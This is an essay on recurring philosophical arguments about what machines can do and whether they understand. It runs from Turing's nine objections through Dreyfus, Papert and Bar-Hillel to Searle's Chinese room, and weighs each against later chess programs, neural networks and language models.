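# Recurring arguments about the limits of machine intelligence, from Dreyfus and Searle to language models

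## The dispute since 1950 and the kinds of claim made in it

Since the first electronic computers ran in the 1940s, philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have argued about what machines will be able to do, and whether a machine that did it would really be thinking. The arguments have changed much less than the machines. Sceptics and enthusiasts both keep returning to a few argument forms, which are patterns of premises and conclusion that anyone can reuse for a different machine and task. One form is "No machine has ever done X, so no machine will", and people have used chess, translation and poetry as X. Another, more popular with optimists, is "Machines keep getting better at X, so they will soon master it".

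### Turing's catalogue of objections

The English mathematician Alan Turing drew up the first real catalogue of these arguments. He had already given a talk on the subject in 1947 and written a report in 1948, though according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* neither was published in his lifetime. In October 1949 he debated it in Manchester with, among others, the mathematician Max Newman and the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In the surviving notes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Newman remarks that logic cannot settle the matter. He thought it rested on a belief that machines can do nothing radically new, and that people would have to investigate that belief by experiment.

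Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to argue about and put a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one a person and one a computer, and has to work out which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes. He then took up nine objections:

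1. *Theological.* Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people and not to machines.
2. *"Heads in the sand".* Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible.
3. *Mathematical.* Theorems of logic, Gödel's above all, show that any given machine must fail on some questions, and human minds supposedly escape this limit.
4. *Consciousness.* A machine that writes a sonnet without feeling anything does not equal a brain.
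5. *Various disabilities.* Machines may do many things, but they will never do X.
6. *Lady Lovelace's objection.* Machines originate nothing and do only what people know how to order.
7. *Continuity in the nervous system.* Nerves do not work in separate steps, so a machine that does cannot mimic them.
8. *Informality of behaviour.* No set of rules covers everything a person should do, so people are not machines.
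9. *Extrasensory perception.* A telepathic human could beat any computer at the game.

Three of these need more detail, because later critics have leaned on them so heavily.

Turing took the argument from consciousness from a 1949 lecture by Jefferson, who would not grant that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". The argument needs the premises that thinking requires feeling and that nothing a machine does can show that it feels. Turing challenged the second premise. He pointed out that by the same standard nobody has grounds for believing that other people think, and that we rely instead on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination in which the machine defends its poem. Asked why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, the machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan. When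 the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, it objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing expected that answers like these would lead most supporters of the objection to abandon it rather than deny that other people have minds. But a person can credit other people with feelings because they have the same sort of body and brain, and doubt that a computer feels because it has neither, without being sceptical about other minds in general. Turing would have needed a further argument to show that this difference is irrelevant. He granted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but thought that his question about the game could be answered without solving it.

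People who use the argument from various disabilities accept what machines have done so far but claim that no machine will ever do some further thing, X. Turing's examples of X included having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and using words properly. He observed that people seldom supported such claims, and he suspected that the claims rested on an unspoken induction. Someone has seen thousands of machines, all of them clumsy and each good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines have to be like that. English children reason in the same way when they decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Turing's reply shows that the sample is bad, but it gives no positive reason to expect a machine to do any particular thing on the list. He added that some of these objections are really about consciousness.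 If someone describes a method by which a machine could do X, the objector is usually unimpressed, because any such method must be mechanical and therefore seems "rather base".

The sixth objection comes from Ada Lovelace's notes, written in the 1840s, on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything, and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She was warning readers against exaggerated hopes, and in the same passage she warned against undervaluing a new thing once the first excitement has passed. Turing replied that her evidence concerned one design and could not show what every possible machine would lack. He also said that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out too hastily what they would do, and he expected a critic to credit the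 surprise to a creative act of his own mind rather than to the machine. His better point was that knowing a set of rules is very different from knowing what follows from them. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

Turing's strongest reply to Lovelace came at the end of his 1950 paper, where he discussed machines that learn. The teacher of such a machine, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace's objection assumes that somebody knows how to order each thing the machine does, which is not true of a machine that has learned its behaviour. This reply does not settle whether the results should be called "original".

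### Written rules, trained networks and the main dates

Turing had a practical reason for wanting machines to learn. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this pace sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could play the imitation game. He suggested writing a simpler program, like a child's mind, and educating it. Researchers later tried both writing the full program themselves and training it, and for decades they treated the two approaches as rivals.

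The field got its name from a funding proposal. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months studying the subject at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these that summer. They thought computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but saw the main obstacle as not yet knowing how to write programs that made full use of them.

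Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged the proposal very wrong about how hard these tasks were. They also thought it was the most reliable-looking forecast available at the time, since the four people who wrote it knew as much about computing as anyone alive. Their verdict is fair about the difficulty but a little harsh on the wording, which promised an advance rather than a finished machine.

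The conjecture about precise description suits *symbolic AI*, the approach that dominated from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which people write the rules and symbols that a program uses. A symbolic translation program, for instance, contains a dictionary and a grammar that somebody typed in. An early success was the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon that searched for proofs using rules of thumb. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) recounts that it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic.

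A *neural network* consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. Instead of writing rules for the task, its makers show the network examples, measure how far its output is from the right one, adjust the connection strengths (the network's *parameters*) to shrink the error, and repeat this a great many times. To build a translator this way, they would feed it sentences paired with their translations. The Dartmouth agenda also included "neuron nets", and in 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed an early network, the perceptron, whose successors he expected to form concepts and translate languages. In 1969 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, and Seymour Papert published a book on what networks with a single layer could not compute. By Chauvet's account, the symbolic camp then controlled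 most of the money, journals and graduate programmes for more than a decade.

The two best-known critics both criticized the symbolic programs of their day, but neither limited his criticism to them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 paper, *Alchemy and AI*, and in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, that human thinking depends on things such programs lack. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a program could behave exactly like a person who understands Chinese and still understand nothing.

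Interest in neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, when several research groups found ways to train networks with more layers, and again, on a far larger scale, in the 2010s. The second revival produced the *language model*, a neural network that its makers first train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further on feedback and tasks. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) starts from a stricter definition, under which a language model is trained only to predict text. The difference matters when people argue about what "a language model" can do. Much of the progress since has come from *scaling*, which means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters.

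As of December 2026, language models hold long conversations, write working software and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use them, and people argue as much as ever about whether the models think.

### Three meanings of "machines cannot translate"

Part of the dispute is a disagreement about facts, and part arises because people use the same words to make different kinds of claim. Rapaport, writing in January 2026, gives the word "AI" as an example. He holds that AI has not yet succeeded if it is the study of whether all of cognition is computable, but has succeeded if it is the attempt to build a computer that people can talk to and put to use. He also describes two kinds of judge. A "credulous" judge chats with the system and takes it for intelligent, while an "incredulous" one, typically an expert, probes for what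 is missing, so the two can reach opposite verdicts on the same machine.

The sentence "machines cannot translate" can express at least three claims, and evidence that bears heavily on one may be irrelevant to another.

A **capability claim** is about what machines will or will not observably be able to do, such as the claim that no machine will ever translate as well as a competent human translator. To test this claim, researchers could give machines and professionals the same unseen passages and ask bilingual readers to rank the translations without knowing who produced them. The two sides would first have to agree on the languages, the kind of text and the standard, since translating a menu differs from translating a poem. When Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that computers could translate most passages "to at least an understandable level", that was enough to refute the claim that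 machines would never produce rough translations, but not the claim that they would never translate literature well. One success at the agreed standard refutes a claim that machines will never succeed, but failures show only that the machines tested so far fell short. Conversely, a prediction that machines will translate perfectly *some day* can't be shown wrong unless it includes a date.

It may instead be a **method claim**, which says that one particular approach will fall short of the goal, whatever others may achieve. An example is "Nobody will get good translations out of hand-written grammars", which a neural network that translates well does not refute. The proper test is to give the approach enough time, money and talent and see whether its results level off short of the goal. That requires knowing what counts as part of the approach. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory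 and another of the Dartmouth four, suggested in a remark quoted by Chauvet that efficient translation might need "a different type of computer than any we have today", one whose single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions. He was wrong if he meant the hardware, because neural networks translate on ordinary digital computers, but close to right if he meant how the work is organised, since the function of a single unit in a trained network is often very hard to describe.

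The speaker may instead be making an **inner-property claim**, that the machine has no idea what either text means even if its translations are flawless. Claims of this kind deny that a machine has understanding, meaning or consciousness however well it performs, so no translation score can count against them. Searle said explicitly that his argument put no limit on performance. Testing such a claim would have to start with an argument about what understanding consists in. If, according to that argument, a machine would need some particular internal organisation, then *interpretability* research, which examines a model's internal workings to find how it produces its outputs, might show whether a given model has it. Without such a criterion, researchers would not know what to look for, which is just as much a problem for someone who claims that the machine *does* understand.

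People switch between these claims, often without noticing. A critic might predict that a machine will translate badly, then see it translate well and reply that it isn't *really* translating. The critic has switched from a capability claim to an inner-property claim. The inner property may have been the critic's concern from the start, but then it was no reason to expect bad translations. Enthusiasts make the opposite switch when they treat a high score as proof of understanding.

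### Getting predictions out of arguments

Many philosophical arguments about machines contain no forecast, so they are hard to check against what later happened. Armstrong and colleagues count as a prediction any statement about future AI that could turn out false. Where an author has not made one, they look for the most reasonable testable statement that the argument, or the intuition behind it, would support. The author may well reject this *extracted prediction*, but Armstrong and colleagues do not think that rules it out. They do warn against the old debating trick of exaggerating an opponent's thesis and understating one's own.

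Extraction often shows how little an argument rules out. One of their examples is Bruce Edmonds's use of a set of mathematical results to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. This still allows a program that beats every human in every situation humans will ever meet, so it barely narrows the possible futures of AI, although at first it seems to rule AI out.

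Among other things, they extract from Searle's paper the prediction that symbolic AI would fail because its builders mistook labels for understanding. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, could obey the command "pick up a big red block", but having the word "red" in its vocabulary did not give it a grasp of red things in general. They score this prediction as correct, but it deserves less credit than that suggests. Searle's argument applies to every program, so the failure of one family of programs is not special evidence for it. Symbolic AI had also been in decline for decades by 2014, so they knew which prediction would look good. They warn about hindsight themselves and concede that the decline does not vindicate Searle's approach. An extracted prediction is most valuable when someone could have written it down from the original text alone, before the outcome was known.

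Whether a prediction came true is also a separate question from whether the argument for it was good. Turing's eighth objection, as he reconstructs it, is that people would be no better than machines if they lived by a complete set of rules, but there is no such set of rules, so people are not machines. This is a fallacy. Similarly, rain makes the pavement wet, but when it is not raining the pavement may be dry, or it may be wet because someone has just washed it. Exposing the fallacy removes one reason for believing that people are not machines, and leaves the belief as likely as the other evidence makes it.

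The same is true of forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues think that a sensible reader in 1965 had little reason to trust Dreyfus, an outsider to computing who contradicted the experts, but that he was right that the optimism of the time would fade. Good reasoning can also lead to a wrong conclusion if it starts from a false premise. Turing called the ninth objection "quite a strong one" because he believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming.

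## Machines lack something human thinking depends on

Critics often argue from how people do a task to what machines cannot do. Someone notices that strong chess players have a feel for the board and that chess programs have none, and concludes that programs will never play well. The form is:

1. People do task T by means of ingredient I.
2. Machines of this kind lack I.
3. So machines of this kind cannot do T.

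The conclusion follows only if the critic adds two premises, which usually go unstated. The first is that T cannot be done without I; otherwise the machine might do T another way. The second is that machines of this kind cannot acquire I; otherwise the conclusion holds only until someone builds a better one.

It is hard to define intuition so that computers plausibly can't have it and good chess plausibly requires it. If intuition is a conscious feel for the board, many people will believe that a computer can never have it, but it is far from obvious that good chess requires such a feeling. Good chess probably does require intuition if the word means whatever directs a player to the promising moves, but a program might learn that. Both critics and the people who answer them can switch between the two definitions without noticing.

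### What the early programs lacked

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought progress in these fields had stalled, in most cases after quick early successes, because people process information in ways that the programs did not.

Dreyfus took his chess example from a player who was thinking aloud. The player first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then worked through moves: if I push this pawn and the bishop retreats, I can give check and win the rook. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon, who followed the Logic Theorist with a chess program, had estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player could hardly have found the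 rook by checking every piece and every possible defender. If the player had done this checking unconsciously, Dreyfus asked, why switch to slow conscious counting instead of letting the unconscious process run until it found the best move? He concluded that cues from all over the board stay on the fringe of consciousness and make some areas look interesting. This is a good argument that players do something besides counting out, but it does not show that no computer could do it too.

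The other two missing abilities were telling the essential from the accidental and tolerating ambiguity. Newell, Shaw and Simon had given one of their programs a way to plan logic proofs, but they had first sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves. Dreyfus took this to mean that they had supplied the insight before the program started. Ambiguity arises in a phrase like "stand near me", which means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test. People use the situation to make the meaning only as precise as they need.

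Dreyfus saw that none of this yet proved a limit. He granted that computers might process the same information "in their own way", and that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, although nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. So he needed a reason why no substitute would work, and he gave three:

- *Too many facts.* Someone betting on a horse may need to know that it is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just fought with the owner. A machine that examines every possibly relevant fact never finishes, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the decisive one.
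- *A regress.* To sort essential facts from inessential ones, a program needs a planning program, which needs a further program to do its own sorting, and so on.
- *A circle.* The meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists of other words. A machine that needs definite meanings must settle every word before it can settle any.

He then divided intelligent activity into four areas. He expected programs to do well at rote association and at simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses or draughts (checkers). He expected them to make only a little progress in complex formal tasks such as chess and Go, and to fail at informal activities such as translating ordinary language, solving riddles and recognising distorted patterns. Significant progress in the last two areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and he thought the boundary was near. This claim covered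 every digital computer, not just the methods used in the programs of 1965.

### Four assumptions and the role of the body

In his 1972 book the question was why researchers stayed so confident. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed four assumptions to them and rejected each one:

1. *Biological.* The brain works in discrete steps, with something like on/off switches. He answered that the rate at which a nerve cell fires may carry the information, and a rate varies continuously.
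2. *Psychological.* The mind handles pieces of information by following formal rules, as a program does. He answered that the steps of the programs never fully matched what people reported while solving the same problems, and that researchers filled the gaps by supposing unconscious steps.
3. *Epistemological.* It is possible to express everything people know in formal rules. He answered that someone must judge when a rule applies, and that adding rules for applying rules never ends unless a grasp of the situation ends it.
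4. *Ontological.* The world consists of separate facts that are what they are regardless of the situation. He answered that relevance depends on human purposes. The weight of a chess piece means nothing to a player, but may matter to a manufacturer.

The first two assumptions are about people. If they are false, researchers lose a reason for optimism, but machines might still succeed by working differently from people. The other two are about what anyone could put into a computer, so they are more directly relevant to what machines can do.

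Neural networks complicate the third assumption. Nobody gives them rules for recognising a face, but a trained network is a very long piece of arithmetic that an ordinary digital computer carries out, so in that sense it does express the skill formally. Dreyfus was right that people could not state such skills as usable rules, but this did not mean that digital computers could not have them. He came close to this distinction when he remarked that a program could simulate a network of randomly connected nerve cells but would in no sense be a "heuristic program", meaning one that relies on rules of thumb. His objection to rules of thumb therefore did not apply to such networks, although his claim about digital computers ruled them out too.

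The book also put more weight on the body. People learning to drive or dance begin by following rules awkwardly, and then the body takes over. A blind man using a cane attends to the things it touches and not to the pressure in his palm. Dreyfus suggested that people build up such skills without geometry. Someone waves a hand, happens to touch something useful, and follows the principle "Do that again." A robot of the time had to calculate where its arm was and where it should go. To play table tennis, it would have to finish calculating before the ball arrived, and Dreyfus thought the outlook "not very promising". He accepted that one could in principle build an artificial agent with a body out of sufficiently human-like components, but he doubted that a digital computer could control one.

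Reinforcement learning can also be fairly summarized as "do that again", because a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a reward. Researchers now train robots this way on digital computers. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind reported that a table-tennis robot trained partly by reinforcement learning in simulation had won 13 of 29 matches against people. It beat all the beginners and lost to all the advanced players.

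### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a colleague of Dreyfus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answered Dreyfus's early papers in an angry draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert accused him of getting his facts wrong, ignoring recent work and repeating two fallacies.

He called one of them the "superhuman human" fallacy. In the horse-race argument, Dreyfus faults a machine for sometimes missing a decisive fact, but people at the races miss such facts all the time. If intelligence means never overlooking anything that matters, people lack it too. This is a strong reply to the argument as stated. Dreyfus could still have said that people are much better than programs at noticing what matters, which was true in 1968, but a difference of degree does not prove a permanent limit.

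The "unthinkable" fallacy is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot think of one. Papert took the circle of words and context as his example and compared it to a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither x nor y can be found first, but solving the equations together gives x = 100 and y = 1, so mutual dependence is not an obstacle in itself. Papert did not know how to write the corresponding equations for the words in a sentence, and he conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem. He had shown only that a proof of impossibility failed, not that machines could resolve the ambiguity.

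Papert also complained that Dreyfus never thought about quantities. In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus wrote that a draughts program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Even with only five legal moves at each turn, that comes to about 95 trillion sequences, which would take three years to explore at a million a second. Papert argued that the same neglect of numbers let Dreyfus draw conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. I think this was the most important point in the memo, because so much later progress came from scaling.

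Papert mocked the "romantic kind of cyberneticist" who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organizing machines. He held that it comes from knowledge and definable operations on that knowledge. But the machines that later translated and conversed well were trained networks, which are closer to what he mocked. He was right, though, that an intelligent system would have to be very large, and that small programs written by one or two people were weak evidence about the limits of computers.

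### Two ways around intuition in chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and two years later he lost to one. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt had added fifty rules of thumb, based on his own knowledge of chess, to an earlier student program. The program became known as MacHack, and the game list *Mac Hack VI (Computer)* records that it beat Dreyfus in 37 moves.

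When a newsletter reprinted Dreyfus's game against MacHack above his sentence about amateur chess, he protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if MacHack did not count as a significant development, the supposed boundary was above the level at which most people play, and nobody was deluded in hoping to reach ordinary human competence. If it did count, Papert argued, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had already failed once.

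The game is weak evidence. According to CASTAC's anthropology blog, Greenblatt later remarked that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player, and Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur". MacHack's tournament results are more informative. ChessBase puts the program at the level of a local club player, with an official rating of 1523 and a best result of a draw against a player rated 1880. By 1972 Dreyfus thought that the program had "reached a point of saturation", as he would expect given the limits of digital computers.

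Chess programs kept improving, and Newborn (2020), in *The Laughing is Over*, gives much of the credit to the computer tournaments that began in 1970. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. It followed some forcing lines further than others, which is a crude substitute for zeroing in, but it had nothing like a player's sense of the whole board. Playing chess at that level therefore does not require human intuition.

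AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, avoided the argument in the other way. It started with only the rules and trained a neural network on millions of games it played against itself. The network takes in the whole board and produces a set of promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A search then explores those moves. In results that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 155 of their thousand games and lost 6.

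Course notes from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, compare the patterns in AlphaZero's network to fringe consciousness, because the network seems to respond to the entire board and proposes moves without searching through lists. The comparison seems right about what the two do, but it gives no reason to think that AlphaZero is conscious of anything.

AlphaZero plays much as Dreyfus said people play, by zeroing in and then counting out. He had suggested that a player who zeroed in and left the counting to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". He described human chess well but was wrong that a digital computer could only count out.

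### World knowledge and the box in the pen

The best-known example of something machine translation lacks comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and an early full-time researcher in the field. In a 1960 report that Dreyfus quotes at length, Bar-Hillel imagined a child called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are.

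Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. A programmer could add a rule for this sentence, but it would not help with the next one. The general remedy would be to give the computer a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. Dreyfus added that even if the list of facts were finite, no machine could search it in time.

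Both of them pictured the knowledge as a list of statements. A language model acquires it as a by-product of learning to predict text and stores it in the strengths of its connections, so there is no list to search. Current models translate the pen sentence correctly. The sentence is famous and may well have been in their training data, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, but a program can have enough of it.

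He made a more careful claim in the same report, that machines would never consistently translate well unless their programs let them learn "in a sophisticated sense". This claim about method has held up well. Dreyfus also rejected this possibility, arguing that learning a language already requires the human abilities that machines lack.

Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, follow a similar ambiguity through several generations of translation systems, using the text "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A system with hand-written rules handles one sentence at a time, so it may well choose the bird. One that pieces together stored examples gets the sense right if its database contains a suitable sentence. A statistical system picks the movement because "duck" usually means that when it appears near "football". These are illustrations,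 not test results, but they show that the later systems get the context from how people use words, so nobody has to write it down.

Each layer of a language model adjusts the representation of every word using other words, in many models only the earlier ones. The interpretation develops over many layers, and no word's meaning has to be settled first. This is much closer to Papert's simultaneous equations than to the circle. Centrone and colleagues conclude that such systems call the old critique into question, "at least from a purely behaviourist perspective", which leaves open whether the machines understand what they translate.

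### Systematic structure and explicit symbols

When interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, critics argued that these machines lacked another ingredient of human thought. In a 1988 paper, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by saying that thoughts have parts, which the mind can recombine as a grammar recombines words. A network that merely associates patterns with each other could have the first thought and lack the second. If someone built a network that always had both, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it implemented a symbol system, and that the symbols explained why it had both thoughts.

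This last step protects the theory from most experiments, because its defenders can count a network's failure as confirmation and explain its success by saying that the network contains symbols. To test that explanation, researchers would have to use interpretability methods to look inside the network for separable parts that it recombines.

The behaviour is easier to test. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became two steps. When they held back commands at random, the best networks got over 99 per cent of them right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, together with many combinations of other verbs, and tested them on commands such as "jump twice". Accuracy fell to about 1 per cent, although a child who knows "walk twice" and "jump" would have no trouble with these commands.

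In 2023 the same two researchers published a standard kind of network that passed the "jump" test almost perfectly. They had trained it on a long series of small invented languages in which the words kept changing their meanings, so that it had to learn to recombine them. It still failed when the correct answer was longer than any in its training. A Google team had reported in 2022 that a large language model got over 99 per cent of the long commands right after seeing 14 examples of how to break a command into smaller ones. The commands had been public for years and some may have been in the model's training data, so this is not a perfect test of generalising to something new. Even so, the 2018 result now seems to reflect those particular networks and their training rather than a limit of neural networks in general.

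The psychologist Gary Marcus has defended a related claim for more than twenty years. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that minds need explicit symbols, especially variables, which let a rule apply to anything. In one test, he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. People see that the rule is "repeat the number" and can copy an odd number straight away. A simple network gets it wrong because it has never had to put a 1 in the last place. Modern language models don't fail in this particular way, since they can copy strings they have never seen.

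Marcus now thinks the best systems combine networks with symbolic tools. In 2025 he argued that models which do better when they can write and run code had vindicated him. His argument has some merit, because a program is a highly explicit symbol system. But the mathematical results of those years are mixed evidence for his view. AlphaProof, which Centrone and colleagues cite for its skill in advanced mathematics, uses a network trained to write proofs that a symbolic program checks. It helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard by writing their proofs in ordinary language. Symbolic tools still help get exact answers and catch errors, but the claim that networks cannot reason at that level without them is no longer tenable.

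### Physical experience

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models lack experience of the physical world. In his view, an intelligent machine needs a *world model*, an internal means of predicting what will happen next and what its own actions would change, and it should learn this largely from video and other sensory data. In a podcast interview in January 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text explains this, and that a model trained only on text would therefore never learn it, however powerful it became.

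Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly. The inference fails because readers can work out facts that a text does not state. People often write about cups on trays, luggage on trains and what happens when someone jogs a table. So the example refutes the claim that models cannot learn such facts from text well enough to answer questions about them.

It does not refute the claim that text is a poor way to learn to *act*. Saying that a cup will move with the table is much easier than carrying a full cup across a room, which requires continuous predictions about weight, grip and sloshing liquid. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a system built on LeCun's ideas. After training on over a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how robot arms should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no data from. LeCun left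 Meta at the end of that year to start a company that builds world models.

Other robotics groups begin with a network already trained on text and images from the web, and then train it on robot data. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used this approach for robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though not reliably. Both approaches use data from cameras and robots, so both fit the view that text is not enough for physical skill. The groups disagree about whether language models are a good place to start, and the results so far do not settle the question.

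These critics also still have a case about how much data machines need. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on roughly as much language as a child gets, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The models got more than a hundred thousand times as much. Children also see and touch things, and evolution has given them a head start, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, people clearly learn language from far less of it, and a built-in sense of structure or a body could be part of the explanation. But this argument is about how much text learning takes, and a machine that needs far more than a child may still end up knowing more than an adult.

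### Systems that add the missing part

Many current systems combine a language model with search, a code interpreter, or the ability to take in images. When one succeeds, its makers tend to say it has refuted the critics, and the critics say it has adopted their ideas. Who is right depends on what the critic ruled out. Dreyfus ruled out digital computers, so he cannot claim a network plus a search program as a success, since both run on digital computers. Marcus criticised networks *without* symbolic machinery, so a network that runs code is consistent with his view. LeCun's claim about the table was about training on text alone, so a model also trained on video does not test it.

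However, a result can be consistent with a critic's view without confirming it. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that the added part makes the difference, by removing it and running the same test again. DeepMind researchers did something close to this for chess in 2024. They trained a network to judge moves without looking ahead, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It had learned from positions that the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated by searching, so search contributed to the training but wasn't needed during play. A critic who says that networks need search would have to specify whether they need it in training or during play.

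## The Chinese room and arguments from what is hard to imagine

Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel expected machines to fail at certain tasks. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was willing to suppose that a machine does its task perfectly, and argued that it would still understand nothing. His argument and several older ones have roughly this form:

1. Describe how the machine works, one small step at a time.
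2. There is no understanding to be seen in any of these steps.
3. So the machine does not understand.

The conclusion follows only if understanding is always visible to someone who looks at the small steps. People who argue this way rarely state that premise, and brains are an obvious problem for it, because a nerve cell releasing chemicals onto the next cell doesn't look like understanding either.

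### Leibniz's mill and Dneprov's stadium

Gottfried Leibniz gave an early version of this kind of argument in his *Monadology* of 1714. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts that he imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that could explain perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine.

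Leibniz could accept the same conclusion about brains because he did not think that matter perceives, but someone who believes that brains produce thought cannot. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see squirts of chemicals and no thoughts. If brains nevertheless produce thought, failing to see thoughts in the mill does not show that the mill has none. Leibniz did identify a real puzzle, since nobody can yet explain how moving parts give rise to experience, but the puzzle applies to people as much as to machines.

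In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The story illustrates only that no individual student had to know Portuguese, but its hero takes the result as proof that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

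### Inside the room

Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. It held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Told that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and that he stormed out without paying, it could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never said so. Searle had no objection to using such programs as tools for studying the mind, which he called "weak AI". He objected to "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His thought experiment goes as follows:

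1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. To him it is meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules mention only the symbols' shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with more rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers.
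5. In time he and the programmers get so good at this that nobody can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands only the English stories. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program cannot make a computer understand. A better program would not help, because he could follow "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing.

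The Chinese room is a cleverer set-up than Leibniz's mill. Leibniz's visitor has to judge as an observer whether the machinery perceives anything, whereas Searle is part of the machinery and can report that he doesn't understand.

### Three replies and Searle's answers

According to the **systems reply**, Searle is only one part of the room, as a processor is one part of a computer. The whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese, even though Searle does not.

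Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. If he doesn't understand, he argued, the system can't, because it is just a part of him.

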